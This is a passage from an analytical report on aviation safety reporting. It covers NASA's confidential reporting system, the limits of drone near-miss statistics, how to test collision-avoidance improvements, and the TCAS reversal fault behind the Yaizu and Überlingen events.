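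In a law journal article, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) writes that the number of reports "fell dramatically" after immunity ended, and that the FAA abandoned the system because so few were coming in. This is the best-known evidence that immunity matters, but Eisenbraun gives no yearly counts and relies on testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing about whether to keep a later form of immunity. Eisenbraun also writes that immunity ended after about a year, but the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four. The FAA canceled its postage-free reporting form on the same day that immunity ended, so some of the fall may have been due to the extra effort of reporting. Reports probably did fall, and fear was probably one reason, but the size of its effect is unknown.

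### Why NASA receives the reports

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The accident added to pressure for a system that would collect reports of all kinds of hazards, and the FAA started one in 1975. It offered immunity, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct. Most aviation organizations still opposed it. According to Eisenbraun, pilots and others who had contributed to the earlier near-miss study believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted a third party to handle the reports.

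In 1976 the FAA gave that job to NASA, the US space agency, which was to be an "honest broker" between the two sides. NASA also does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. In the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA first passes any report of a crime or accident to the Justice Department or the NTSB. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then detaches the strip with the reporter's name and contact details, mails it back as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details before adding the report to its database.

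Eisenbraun writes that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA. NASA soon received more than 5,000 a year, although the scheme's designers had expected 2,000. The FAA's scheme had also offered immunity, so immunity alone cannot explain the increase. It probably mattered more that people trusted NASA and that the pilots' and controllers' organizations now recommended the scheme to their members.

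In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the immunity while keeping reporters anonymous. Bond said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had prevented another 116. On those figures, immunity had blocked about a quarter of the cases. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

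John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the damage. He found that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. In another 40% or so, the FAA's own equipment or procedures were at fault. There was also evidence that the FAA could learn something new from NASA's reports. Near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at night where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. This was the second such incident reported to NASA, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA alerted it.

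Michal Tamuz's *Learning Disabilities for Regulators* (2001) examines how a regulator that enforces rules gives people a reason to hide the events it most needs to learn from. Giving the reports to NASA separates learning from enforcement. But the evidence is then anonymous, and the NTSB considered it useless for investigating a particular flight.

The FAA and its critics compromised in 1979, and much of that compromise survives. Immunity once protected everyone involved, but now it protects only the person who filed the report. The FAA can still investigate and find a violation, but it does not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate. According to the magazine *Flying*, this protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years. NASA's *UAS Safety Reporting*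 page says drone operators can get the same protection if they file within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

The system survived the change to narrower immunity, which opponents had feared would ruin it. NASA has now collected more than 1.7 million reports, an average of well over 30,000 a year. Air traffic has grown and more kinds of people can file, so narrower immunity may still have discouraged some reports. But the volume suggests that the FAA can punish some violations without losing people's cooperation, as long as it cannot use their own reports against them.

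### Why NASA's counts are not a sample

NASA attaches a warning to the reports it publishes. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 recent reports about drones, says that these reports "cannot be considered a measured random sample" of all such events. One area may seem to have more near misses than another only because more pilots there know about the scheme and are willing to use it. NASA does not know how large these biases are.

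NASA thinks its counts are a lower limit, so if it receives 881 reports of a kind of event, at least 881 such events should have happened. This is reasonable when a pilot admits to flying at the wrong altitude, but less so when a crew reports a drone. NASA does not investigate the reports, and in several of the 50 reports the crew saw something that was "possibly" a drone, or a kite, or an unknown object. Two people may also report the same event.

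The 50 reports are more useful for seeing what people choose to report. Sorting their one-line summaries by subject gives this breakdown:

| Who reported | Main subject | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Drone pilots | Flying where or how the rules did not allow, or might not have | 21 |
| Drone pilots | Loss of control, loss of the radio link, or a crash | 9 |
| Drone pilots | A close encounter with a crewed aircraft | 2 |
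| Pilots of crewed aircraft | A close encounter with a drone or possible drone | 17 |
| Pilots of crewed aircraft | A possible collision with a drone or bird | 1 |

Most of the 32 drone pilots had broken a rule or thought they might have, so they could gain from immunity. At least two had already spoken to the police. A drone pilot who passes near a helicopter without breaking a rule gains no protection by reporting it, and only two of the 32 reported a close encounter. The sample is too small and selective to prove that the lack of protection explains this, and many drone pilots may never notice a passing aircraft. Still, a regulator that wants reports of legal but worrying encounters should not expect immunity to bring in many.

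The FAA's own figures are also ambiguous. An official table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, shows that reports fell 87%, from 758 in 1985 to 102 in 2011. This could mean that near misses became rarer or that pilots reported fewer of them. *Airline Close Calls*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, recounts that the New York Times found near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not tell whether safety had worsened or people were reporting more. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* warned in 1989 that such reports were of limited use for judging overall safety, because they are subjective and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

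### Software that counts controllers' errors

The FAA called it an operational error when a controller failed to keep aircraft the required distance apart. Controllers who reported these errors were often reporting their own mistakes. The FAA's administrator encouraged them to do so under a "no-fault" policy, and reported errors rose by more than half in a year, according to Flying. The magazine suggested that the new policy could account for much of the rise. Automatic detection can help distinguish a real increase in errors from a change in reporting.

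The FAA also had software that detected these errors whether or not controllers reported them. Jansen (2013) reported in USA Today that the Transportation Department's inspector general, which audits the FAA, found that the software's count rose 39% at about the same time. Jeffrey Guzzetti, the assistant inspector general for aviation, therefore concluded that part of the overall increase was a real rise in errors.

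If reports rose by 50% and actual errors rose by 39%, the number of reports per error rose by only about 8% (1.50 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.08). Without the software, the whole increase in reports could easily have been mistaken for greater honesty.

The calculation assumes that the software covered the same airspace, with the same settings, throughout. If the FAA had installed it at more places, the count would have risen even if controllers were making no more errors. The calculation also assumes that errors increased at the same rate in places without the software. An automatic count is therefore no better than a voluntary one for following a trend unless somebody keeps track of where the software is running and what it counts as an error.

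Software also cannot show why a controller made a mistake. NASA considers such explanations the most valuable part of its reports, and 70% of the reports in its early database contained information about human error. Ideally, a regulator would use software to find the events and then ask the people involved to explain them, which works only if they can answer without fear.

### When a drone company holds the log

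A drone's log can record an encounter that a pilot might forget or leave unreported to protect their career. But the company chooses what the log records, how long to keep it and who reads it, and the log may be the only evidence of the encounter.

European law may give a drone company that wants to avoid reports a reason to leave its flight logs unread. According to EASA, the Regulation does not apply to automatic sources such as flight data monitoring, in which airlines routinely analyze data recorded on their flights, though other rules may apply. A drone's log looks like the same kind of source. If it is, neither the duty to report nor the protection for people who report covers an unread log. Once an engineer reads the log and finds a near collision, the engineer may have a personal duty to report it, and the employer is not allowed to retaliate. A regulator could keep companies from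 leaving logs unread by requiring them to screen every log for close encounters within a set time.

Immunity also suits companies poorly. NASA's scheme protects against fines and certificate suspension, but a drone company may be more afraid of losing the waiver that lets it fly beyond its operators' sight. The five-year condition is generous to a private pilot who rarely makes mistakes, but if it applied to a company making thousands of deliveries a week, one violation could remove its protection for the next five years.

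Software faults are harder to forgive than pilot errors. A pilot who misjudges a distance once may well not do it again, so little is lost by letting the mistake go. But if software turns a drone toward a helicopter, every drone with that software may do the same in the same situation, so the regulator can't responsibly promise to ignore the fault. It could promise not to fine a company that reports a fault promptly, and to let the company resume flying as soon as it shows that the fault is fixed. The regulator could also make the penalty for hiding a fault much heavier than a temporary suspension. A company that expects somebody else to find the fault eventually would then have good reason to report it first.

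Removing names would not help much either. Aviation groups got NASA to leave airlines' names and aircraft models out of its database before they agreed to support its reporting scheme in 1976. NASA's recent drone reports do give the make and model. If a company flies a drone of its own design, the model alone identifies the company. But an engineer investigating a software fault needs the model and software version more than almost any other detail, so a report without them would be much less useful.

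Companies may also object that their logs contain trade secrets. Some details could help a competitor, such as the distance at which a camera detects an aircraft or the exact rule that triggers a maneuver. The time and place of an encounter, and how close the aircraft came, reveal much less about the technology. Publishing delivery addresses could compromise customers' privacy, but a regulator could publish an approximate location instead. Neither concern is a good reason to withhold the full log from the regulator, which can receive confidential information without publishing it.

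### Should the reports be public?

The EU has mostly chosen confidentiality. Each country must publish a yearly safety review with combined, anonymous figures, and may also publish anonymous reports. Manufacturers, airlines, researchers and other listed groups can request more information from the central database, but may not pass it on without written consent. Journalists and the general public are not on the list. According to the preamble to the EU's Regulation, countries and EU bodies should not use the information they exchange to set benchmarks for safety performance. A city probably could not use this database to compare the records of two drone companies.

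The argument for keeping reports secret is that people report more when they trust the recipient, and NASA's experience supports it. Publishing each company's report count could also penalize the companies that report most carefully.

The best argument for openness is how the FAA used its own data in the 1980s. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, a report for the US Congress, describes how the FAA fired three-quarters of its controllers after a strike in 1981 and then often cited a fall in near-miss reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A skeptical consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to get the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many were missing from the national database. The FAA did not log a report until an inspector had investigated it, and some reports had never reached headquarters.

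The FAA then corrected its figures:

| Year | Near misses first counted | Corrected count | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 | 66% |
| 1984 | 299 | 589 | 97% |

Near misses rose by 5% between the two years according to the first figures, but by 24% according to the corrected ones. Pilots had reported the near misses, but the reports went missing inside the agency, which was using the totals to defend itself. Outsiders found the error only because they could see the original reports. A drone regulator that has staked its reputation on allowing routine deliveries might also be tempted to undercount, or might be just as disorganized.

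Confidentiality encourages reports from people who could otherwise stay silent, so it makes sense for a remote pilot's account of a mistake. It has much less effect on records that software creates and sends automatically. A regulator could keep the personal accounts confidential and publish the automatic records after a delay, with the date, the approximate place, the closest distance and whether the drone maneuvered. Helicopter pilots could then check whether their close calls were included.

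It is harder to decide whether to name the companies, because a public ranking would favor those whose drones detect the fewest aircraft. Naming them would be fairer if the regulator defined the reportable events, received the original logs and checked them against radar or another independent source. Until then, it would be better to publish the records without company names and let outside researchers see the names in confidence.

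## How much can a set of reports prove?

Even if a drone company honestly reports every near miss it knows about, the regulator cannot tell from the number of reports alone how safe the drones are or whether they are getting safer.

### Counts and rates

Suppose a company reports 10 near misses in its first year and 30 in its second. If its drones flew 20,000 hours in the first year and 100,000 in the second, the rate fell from 5 near misses per 10,000 hours to 3, although the count tripled. The flight hours are the exposure, which is whatever an analyst divides the count by to get a rate. The fall in the rate might still be due to chance. The first year had a sixth of the total flight hours, so with an unchanged rate we would expect about 7 of the 40 near misses in that year, which is not far from the 10 reported.

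For most reports about drones, nobody knows how many drone flights there were over the same period. *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,210 drone sightings reported to the FAA in 2015 and about 2,600 in 2021. The United States had no national system for detecting drones, so it is unclear whether sightings rose faster or more slowly than drone flights.

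The number of official approvals to fly drones near airports is a poor substitute for a count of flights. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) used receivers near three smaller airports to pick up the identification signals that most drones must now broadcast. It matched only 19%, 32% and 53% of the flights detected in the airports' controlled airspace to an approval in the FAA's automated system. Some of the other flights may have had a different kind of permission.

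Wallace and colleagues had rarer data, counts of both close passes and drone flights from the same place. Their sensor, on top of a hotel at Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport, picked up the radio links of drones made by DJI, the largest manufacturer. Software compared the drones' positions with those that crewed aircraft broadcast. Between August 2018 and July 2021, it found 24 passes within 500 feet in 459,549 drone flights, or about one in 19,000.

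Turning that into a rate per hour would be risky. ASSURE's *Integrating Expanded and Non-Segregated UAS Operations into the NAS* (2022) used data from a DJI sensor at the same airport up to January 2020, and 36% of the flights in that data had a recorded duration of zero seconds. The researchers suspected that buildings and terrain blocked the sensor's view of low drones for much of their flights.

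The rate also depends on traffic that the drone company does not control, because a near miss involves two aircraft. If drones and crewed aircraft fly more or less independently, the number of encounters between them is roughly proportional to the product of their numbers. Doubling both the drones and the helicopters in an area would therefore produce about four times as many encounters, or twice as many per drone flight hour, even though the equipment is no worse. Near misses per flight hour therefore describe the risk of an operation in a particular place, while near misses per encounter are a better guide to how well the avoidance system works.

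### What a collision-free record shows

A company might point out that its drones have never hit anything. How much this proves depends on how long they have been flying.

Suppose collisions happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per flight hour. The chance of getting through one hour without a collision is about 1 − *r*. The chance of getting through *N* hours is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *N* times, which is very nearly e^(−*rN*) when *r* is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

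e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*N*

If a company flies *N* hours without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is 3/*N* per hour. If the true rate were any higher, the company would have had less than a 5% chance of flying that long without a collision. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record isn't enough to show that.

A million hours without a collision only shows that the collision rate is probably below one per 333,000 hours. That limit is 12 times the midair collision rate of small private aircraft in the United States. To show a rate below one per ten million hours, a company needs about 30 million hours without a collision. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would take just over ten years to fly that many hours.

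A single collision, even if it was bad luck, raises the bound to 4.7/*N*, so the company would need about 47 million hours in total to meet the requirement.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. A company that replaces its avoidance software every few months can't add up the hours from all the versions unless it has good reason to think the changes didn't affect the risk. Hours flown over empty farmland also prove little about the risk of flying near a hospital helipad. A company will probably never collect 30 million hours under constant conditions, so it also has to rely on simulations, tests and near misses.

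### Detecting an improvement

Near misses, being commoner, can show much sooner whether a change has worked. Suppose a company flies the same number of hours with its old software and its new software. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate of near misses, and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference if there isn't one. It needs about 46 near misses before the change and 23 after. The calculation treats each near miss as something like a coin toss:

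1. If the new software made no difference, each near miss was equally likely to happen before or after the change. If it halved the rate, two happened before for every one after, so each had a 2/3 chance of happening before.
2. Out of *n* near misses, the share that happened before the change will vary by chance. Its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the expected share. This comes to 0.5/√*n* if nothing changed and 0.471/√*n* if the rate halved.
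3. To limit false alarms to 5%, the analyst accepts a difference only if the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from one half. For an improvement, that means a share above 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*.
4. To have an 80% chance of passing this threshold, the expected share of 0.6667 must be 0.84 standard deviations above it. So 0.6667 − 0.396/√*n* = 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*.
5. This gives √*n* = 1.376 ÷ 0.1667 ≈ 8.26, and *n* ≈ 68.2. Rounding up to 69 gives 46 before and 23 after.

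At one near miss per 10,000 flight hours, the company will have 46 after 460,000 hours, which the fleet of 1,000 drones would fly in about two months. If the same test used collisions, at one per ten million hours, the "before" period alone would take more than 150 years.

Smaller improvements need far more data:

| Fall in the rate | Near misses needed before | Near misses needed after |
|---|---|---|
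| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 25% | 219 | 164 |
| 10% | about 1,490 | about 1,340 |

A company with a few dozen near misses a year can therefore tell whether a change made flying much safer or much more dangerous, but not whether it had a small effect. An update that increases near misses by 10% could go unnoticed for years.

These numbers are also right only if near misses happen independently, which they often don't. At Dallas-Fort Worth, three drones accounted for 13 of the 24 close passes. One of them, flying along the approach path to a runway, came within 500 feet of eight airliners in 84 minutes. Statisticians can estimate how many independent events the 24 passes are equivalent to by squaring the total and dividing by the sum of the squares of each drone's passes. If the other 11 passes each involved a different drone, the estimate is 24² ÷ (8² + 3² + 2² + 11), or between six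 and seven. With this much clustering, the company in the example would need about 170 near misses before its software change instead of 46.

The yearly figures from Dallas-Fort Worth show how a simple statistical test can mislead. Wallace and colleagues found one close pass in 2019 and 14 in 2020. If the passes were independent and traffic was equal in both years, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. But two drones were responsible for 11 of the 14 passes. A rule requiring aircraft around the airport to broadcast their position also took effect on 1 January 2020, so the software may have missed earlier passes by aircraft that were not yet equipped. The test therefore can't show that the airspace became more dangerous.

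### Do near misses predict collisions?

A fall in near misses is good news mainly if collisions will fall too. The usual argument for expecting this is the accident pyramid. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every workplace accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a pyramid and concluded that reducing the number of less serious accidents would also reduce the number of major injuries.

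The evidence for a fixed ratio of incidents to accidents is weak. Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check his numbers. When Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large US airlines in 2000, those with more nonfatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths, though fatal crashes were so few that this could easily be chance. In the US figures for 1968, which are more directly relevant, hazardous near misses occurred mostly around large airports, while collisions occurred mostly around small airfields.

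Better evidence supports the more modest idea that near misses and accidents have similar causes. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared them on British railways in 2004 and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between near misses and more serious events. This makes near misses useful for finding what to fix, even if nobody can calculate from them how many accidents to expect.

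With drones, there is also a geometrical reason to expect a ratio between near misses and collisions, at least when neither side sees the other, because how close they pass is then a matter of luck. Seen from the front, the zone that most simulations count as a near midair collision is 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high. The collision zone in the Amazon simulations is about 46 feet wide and 23 feet high, roughly 1/190 of the area. If passes are spread evenly across the larger zone, about one in 190 will be a collision.

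Close passes in which the pilot doesn't try to avoid the drone seem to be common. NASA's set of 50 drone reports includes 17 close encounters described by pilots of crewed aircraft. The pilot took no evasive action in 14 of them, though some may have thought none was needed.

The distances at Dallas-Fort Worth are also roughly what chance would produce. If passes were spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 500 feet, half would be within 354 feet of the center. The median distance was 377 feet for helicopters, 379 feet for private aircraft and 446 feet for airliners, though most of the airliner passes involved the same drone. With so few cases, this is only a rough check.

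An avoidance system upsets this ratio, because it acts on some encounters and not others. In this invented example, a software update makes a drone better at avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position but worse at detecting those that don't:

| Other aircraft | Collisions per near miss | Near misses before | Near misses after | Expected collisions before | Expected collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
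| Broadcasting | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Not broadcasting | 1 in 200 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All | | 1,100 | 700 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Near misses fall by 36% while expected collisions rise by 25%. Broadcasting aircraft account for most of the near misses, but they are less dangerous because the drone usually knows where they are and at least begins to move away. A regulator that looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the company's safety had improved. To avoid this mistake, analysts need to sort near misses by cause and compare each cause separately, paying most attention to those most likely to lead to a collision.

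### How the data go wrong

All these calculations take the count of near misses as given. That count is the actual number of near misses, multiplied by the share that people or equipment notice, multiplied by the share of those that people report. Pilots and companies have reasons not to report, so the share reported can change whenever the penalties do. The share noticed can also change. If a new camera raises it from 40% to 60%, a company will report 50% more near misses in the same traffic, and its record will look worse even though the camera has made its drones safer.

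Pilots also make mistakes about what they see. A drone one foot wide at 300 feet looks as big as one three feet wide at 900 feet, so a pilot who does not know a drone's size cannot judge its distance by how big it looks. According to *Drone spotting*, by AOPA, the American association for private pilots, many sighting reports suggest that the pilot did not know what drones look like. In August 2021, news outlets reported that an airliner had hit a drone after leaving Chicago. The FAA later announced that the plane had probably hit a foil balloon.

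Honest errors in judging distance don't necessarily cancel out. The ring between 500 and 1,000 feet from an aircraft has three times the area of the circle inside it, so there should be about three times as many passes in the ring. Suppose pilots misjudge a fifth of the passes in each area as being in the other. For every 100 true near misses, they would leave out 20 and wrongly add 60, for a total of 140. The real excess would be smaller because pilots see fewer of the more distant drones, but collecting more reports would not eliminate it.

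Software measures distance more consistently, but its log omits the aircraft that the sensors missed, so the log alone can't show what share of aircraft they detect, however many flights it covers. Comparing the log with a second source, such as ground radar, can provide an estimate. Suppose radar detects 50 aircraft near a drone's route, the drone's log contains 40, and 30 are in both. The drone detected 30 of the radar's 50, or 60%. If the two systems miss aircraft independently, the log's 40 should also be about 60% of all the aircraft near the route, which makes the total about 67. The radar and the drone detected 60 between them, so about seven aircraft appear in neither record.

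This method has long been used to count wild animals. Its weak point is that it assumes the two sources are independent. Both the radar and the drone may miss a crop duster flying low behind a hill, which would make the estimate of seven too low, perhaps by a lot.

Changing the definition of a near miss can alter the figures more than any real trend does. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (2015) classed 35.5% of 921 incidents as close encounters. It included cases with a possible danger of collision even if nobody had reported an exact distance. Wallace and colleagues list this result alongside later analyses. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, found near misses in 3.5% of reports from part of the same period. For reports from August 2015 to September 2016, its analyses give 3.4%, while a safety group called the Unmanned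 Aircraft Safety Team found 16% over a period that included those months. Somebody who compared the 35.5% with a later figure of 3.2% might conclude that flying had become ten times safer, even if only the definition had changed.

The same thing happens when a company changes its alert settings or the FAA shrinks the zone in which encounters are reportable. The best protection is to keep the measured distances so that analysts can apply the old definition to the new data. If that isn't possible, the company can apply both definitions for a few months to see how much difference the change makes.

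### Checking reports against drone detectors

Researchers have tried a few times to check how well pilots' reports match what was actually in the air. ASSURE's 2022 study compared 47 drone sightings reported around Dallas-Fort Worth with data from the DJI sensor. The sensor had detected a drone in the general vicinity of the aircraft in only four cases, and in all four the drone was a safe distance away.

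The other 43 pilots may still have seen drones. The sensor detected only DJI models, which made up about 77% of US drone sales by one estimate. But if it had caught every DJI drone, and all 47 reports had been right about the time and place, about 36 should have matched. Some of the gap must come from sensor failures or errors in the reports, but we can't tell from the study how much comes from each. Blocked signals probably aren't the whole explanation, because a rooftop sensor should pick up drones high enough to worry an airline pilot more easily than those flying low among buildings.

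The reports seem to have missed real close passes as well. Wallace and colleagues found three passes within 500 feet at the same airport before the end of 2019, within the period ASSURE covered. Since every matched sighting involved a safe distance, pilots apparently reported none of the three. Sighting reports from the area fell slightly, from 71 in 2019 to 66 in 2020, even though detected close passes rose from one to 14.

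The detection data are also imprecise and incomplete. Wallace and colleagues compared positions recorded up to ten seconds apart. A drone flying at 30 miles per hour covers 440 feet in that time, so a measured distance could be wrong by almost as much as the 500-foot threshold. The error would be small for a hovering drone. The researchers also could not detect other makes of drone, or aircraft that were not broadcasting, so they probably missed some close passes.

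It would be wrong to apply the study's rate of one close pass in 19,000 flights to delivery drones. By the study's breakdown, the drone was above the height set for its location in 18 of the 24 passes, although the conclusion gives the number as 23. The researchers did not have the FAA's approval records, so some of these flights may have been legal. Still, the study mostly covered people flying too high near a major airport, not companies flying planned routes with detect-and-avoid equipment.

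ASSURE's 2025 study tested whether places with heavy drone traffic also had many sightings. The researchers found no clear match around the three airports, but the test was too weak to rule out a connection. They had only 28 sightings, which went back ten years, while the drone data covered about a year. Only five of the sightings were from 2024.

A better study would record drones and crewed aircraft at the same time with the same equipment, then match each report to the recorded tracks. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, a project that began in November 2024, has installed sensors that collect signals from both in some locations. Its preliminary findings describe drone traffic, including many flights above the permitted heights, but do not include a count of near misses.

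### What a useful dataset needs

A regulator could avoid many of these problems by collecting the right details from the start. These are the minimum for records from a drone's software:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Flights and flight hours, by area and software version | To calculate rates and compare versions |
| All encounters, including those that needed no action | To separate the performance of the equipment from the amount of traffic |
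| Software version and alert settings | To trace faults and show where a change breaks the series |
| Date, exact time and position | To match the event with radar or another pilot's report, and to find dangerous places |
| A code for the drone and the flight | To spot clusters and remove duplicates |
| Horizontal and vertical distance at the same moment, with margins of error | To apply any definition of a near miss, including an old one |
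| Whether the other aircraft was broadcasting, which sensors were working, and the distance at first detection | To sort events by cause and find late detections |
| Any alert or maneuver, and whether a person or software started it | To find ignored alerts and harmful maneuvers |
| The tracks of both aircraft | To check the measured distance and replay the encounter without the maneuver |
| Who or what first identified the event, and any other source that confirms it | To estimate how many events each source misses |

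The main thing a company could not supply from its own records is confirmation from another source. A regulator could get it by checking a sample of flights against radar, which would be much cheaper than covering every route.

Reports from pilots need fewer fields, but the choice of fields still matters. ASSURE's 2022 study found that the FAA's sighting reports were mostly free text, and recommended a form with standard answers for details such as the drone's size, its direction from the aircraft and whether the pilot took evasive action. That would make the reports easier to count. But the study's suggested coding reduces the time of day to four categories, such as "morning", which would make it impossible to match a sighting with a particular drone. The form should also keep the exact time.

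Flight hours and software version are much more useful when reported together. Suppose a company reports 12 near misses in 90,000 flight hours with its old software and four in 10,000 hours with its new software. The new version has fewer near misses but three times the rate, at 4 per 10,000 hours compared with 1.3. Four events are too few to be sure that the new version is worse, but they are a good reason to check their logs before installing it on the rest of the fleet.

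## How have encounter records changed collision-avoidance technology?

Records of real encounters helped engineers correct a dangerous fault in TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners. A European project predicted the fault early in 2000, and the fault contributed to a near miss in 2001 and a collision in 2002. Airlines flying in Europe still had until December 2015 to replace the faulty software. Engineers now use similar records to design newer systems and to estimate how much safer those systems make flying.

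### Instructions that should have reversed

When two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, their systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. If the first crew descends anyway, both aircraft descend together. The best remedy is then usually to reverse the instructions, so that the crew who obeyed now climbs. Version 7.0 of the TCAS software, finished in 2000, was the first that could do this when both aircraft had TCAS.

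Some of its rules prevented the reversal when it was most needed:

- It would not reverse while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, explains. Two aircraft descending together from the same altitude can stay within 100 feet until they collide.
- It went on projecting an aircraft's path as if the crew were about to follow the advisory, even while they were doing the opposite.
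- Only the aircraft whose transponder had the lower identification number could start a reversal.

According to *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a EUROCONTROL project found the problem by simulating a realistic mistake, in which a pilot follows a controller's late instruction that contradicts the advisory. The project drafted a correction the same year, before the two events that made the fault well known.

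### Yaizu and Überlingen

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo toward a Japan Airlines DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller confused the two flights and told the 747 to descend. Eight seconds later, the 747's TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The captain kept descending, believing the controller could see all the traffic and doubting the aircraft could climb well at that height. The DC-10's crew followed their own TCAS advisory and also descended.

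The aircraft passed about 135 meters apart near the coastal city of Yaizu. The 747's last-second maneuver injured 100 people aboard, nine of them seriously. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission examined both TCAS units and found nothing abnormal. The 747's system did not strengthen its climb instruction until five seconds before closest approach, although the aircraft had been descending for much of the encounter. The system had calculated that the 747 could still get more than 200 feet above the DC-10 if the crew started climbing.

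The Commission made recommendations about controllers, seat belts and how crews should respond to advisories. Its report came out on 12 July 2002, 11 days after a similar sequence of events killed 71 people.

On 1 July, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they kept descending when their TCAS told them to climb. The Boeing's crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend. Neither system reversed its instruction because the two aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude until they collided at 34,890 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators (BFU), gives the number of deaths.

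Chabert concluded that TCAS had worked as specified at Überlingen but that the reversal rules had not served their purpose. To find the problem in either event, someone had to ask what the equipment should have done, because checking it only against its specification would have shown no fault.

A reversal might not have saved the aircraft, because the Boeing's crew would have needed enough time to act on it. Pilots could also avoid the problem by obeying their advisories, and the BFU recommended that international rules require this whatever a controller says, according to FlightGlobal. But the software needed correcting too, because a last-resort safety system should still work when someone doesn't obey it.

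### How often did the fault arise?

EUROCONTROL's monitors searched radar data, aircraft recordings, and reports from pilots and controllers. They found two cases at one large European airline between April 2001 and May 2002. In October 2006, Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, set out how analysts turned those two cases into a collision risk:

1. The airline flew 30,190 hours a month for 14 months. Two cases in that time is a rate of 4.7 per million flight hours.
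2. From how close the aircraft came in known cases, the analysts put the chance that such a case would end in a collision at 0.0046. Multiplying the two gives 2.2 collisions per 100 million flight hours.
3. Aircraft flew about 12.5 million hours a year in Europe, so the fault would cause about one collision every four years.

The rate in the first step is based on only two cases, so its 95% range is wide, from 0.57 to 17 per million flight hours. If the other figures are right, that is between one collision a year and one every 30 years. Even the lowest rate gives about 2.6 collisions per billion flight hours, which is above the tolerable rate of roughly one per billion for a catastrophe caused by equipment. The estimate was therefore good enough to justify a correction, but not to predict when the next collision would happen.

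Later data suggested that the first estimate was too high. EUROCONTROL's *Collision Risk Due to TCAS Safety Issues* (2010) reports two more reversal failures in 3.4 million flight hours of British and French traffic, or about 0.6 per million hours. That rate is an eighth of the first estimate and barely within its range.

By 2006, investigators knew of 12 cases: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. Zeitlin and colleagues note that every monitoring program set up to look for the fault had found it. Chabert and Drévillon (2008) report in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* that the serious cases in Europe came to light only because somebody was looking for them. This makes sense because a crew can report an advisory they received but will rarely notice that a reversal should have followed.

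Monitoring also exposed a fault in the wording of one advisory. In version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that crews should climb or descend more slowly. In 2003, the crew of an Airbus A320 over France received this advisory while climbing at 3,300 feet per minute. They should have reduced their climb rate to 1,000 feet per minute, but they increased it to more than 6,000. They overshot their assigned altitude by 1,200 feet and passed within 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally of another A320.

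Airlines' flight recordings showed crews going the wrong way in nearly 5% of such advisories. The wording had replaced "Reduce climb, reduce climb" because some pilots had understood that as "Climb". Designers later changed it to "Level off, level off".

Chabert and Drévillon expected that, with both faults present, Europe would have one collision every three years. EUROCONTROL's 2010 update lowered this estimate to one every seven and a half years, still about ten times the tolerable rate.

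### The redesign and the mandate

The new reversal software compares what the crew is doing with what the advisory told them to do. If they are going the opposite way, it projects their actual path instead of the one they should be flying. It also permits a reversal within 100 feet if the aircraft are heading for the same altitude, and this check bypasses the restriction on which aircraft can start a reversal.

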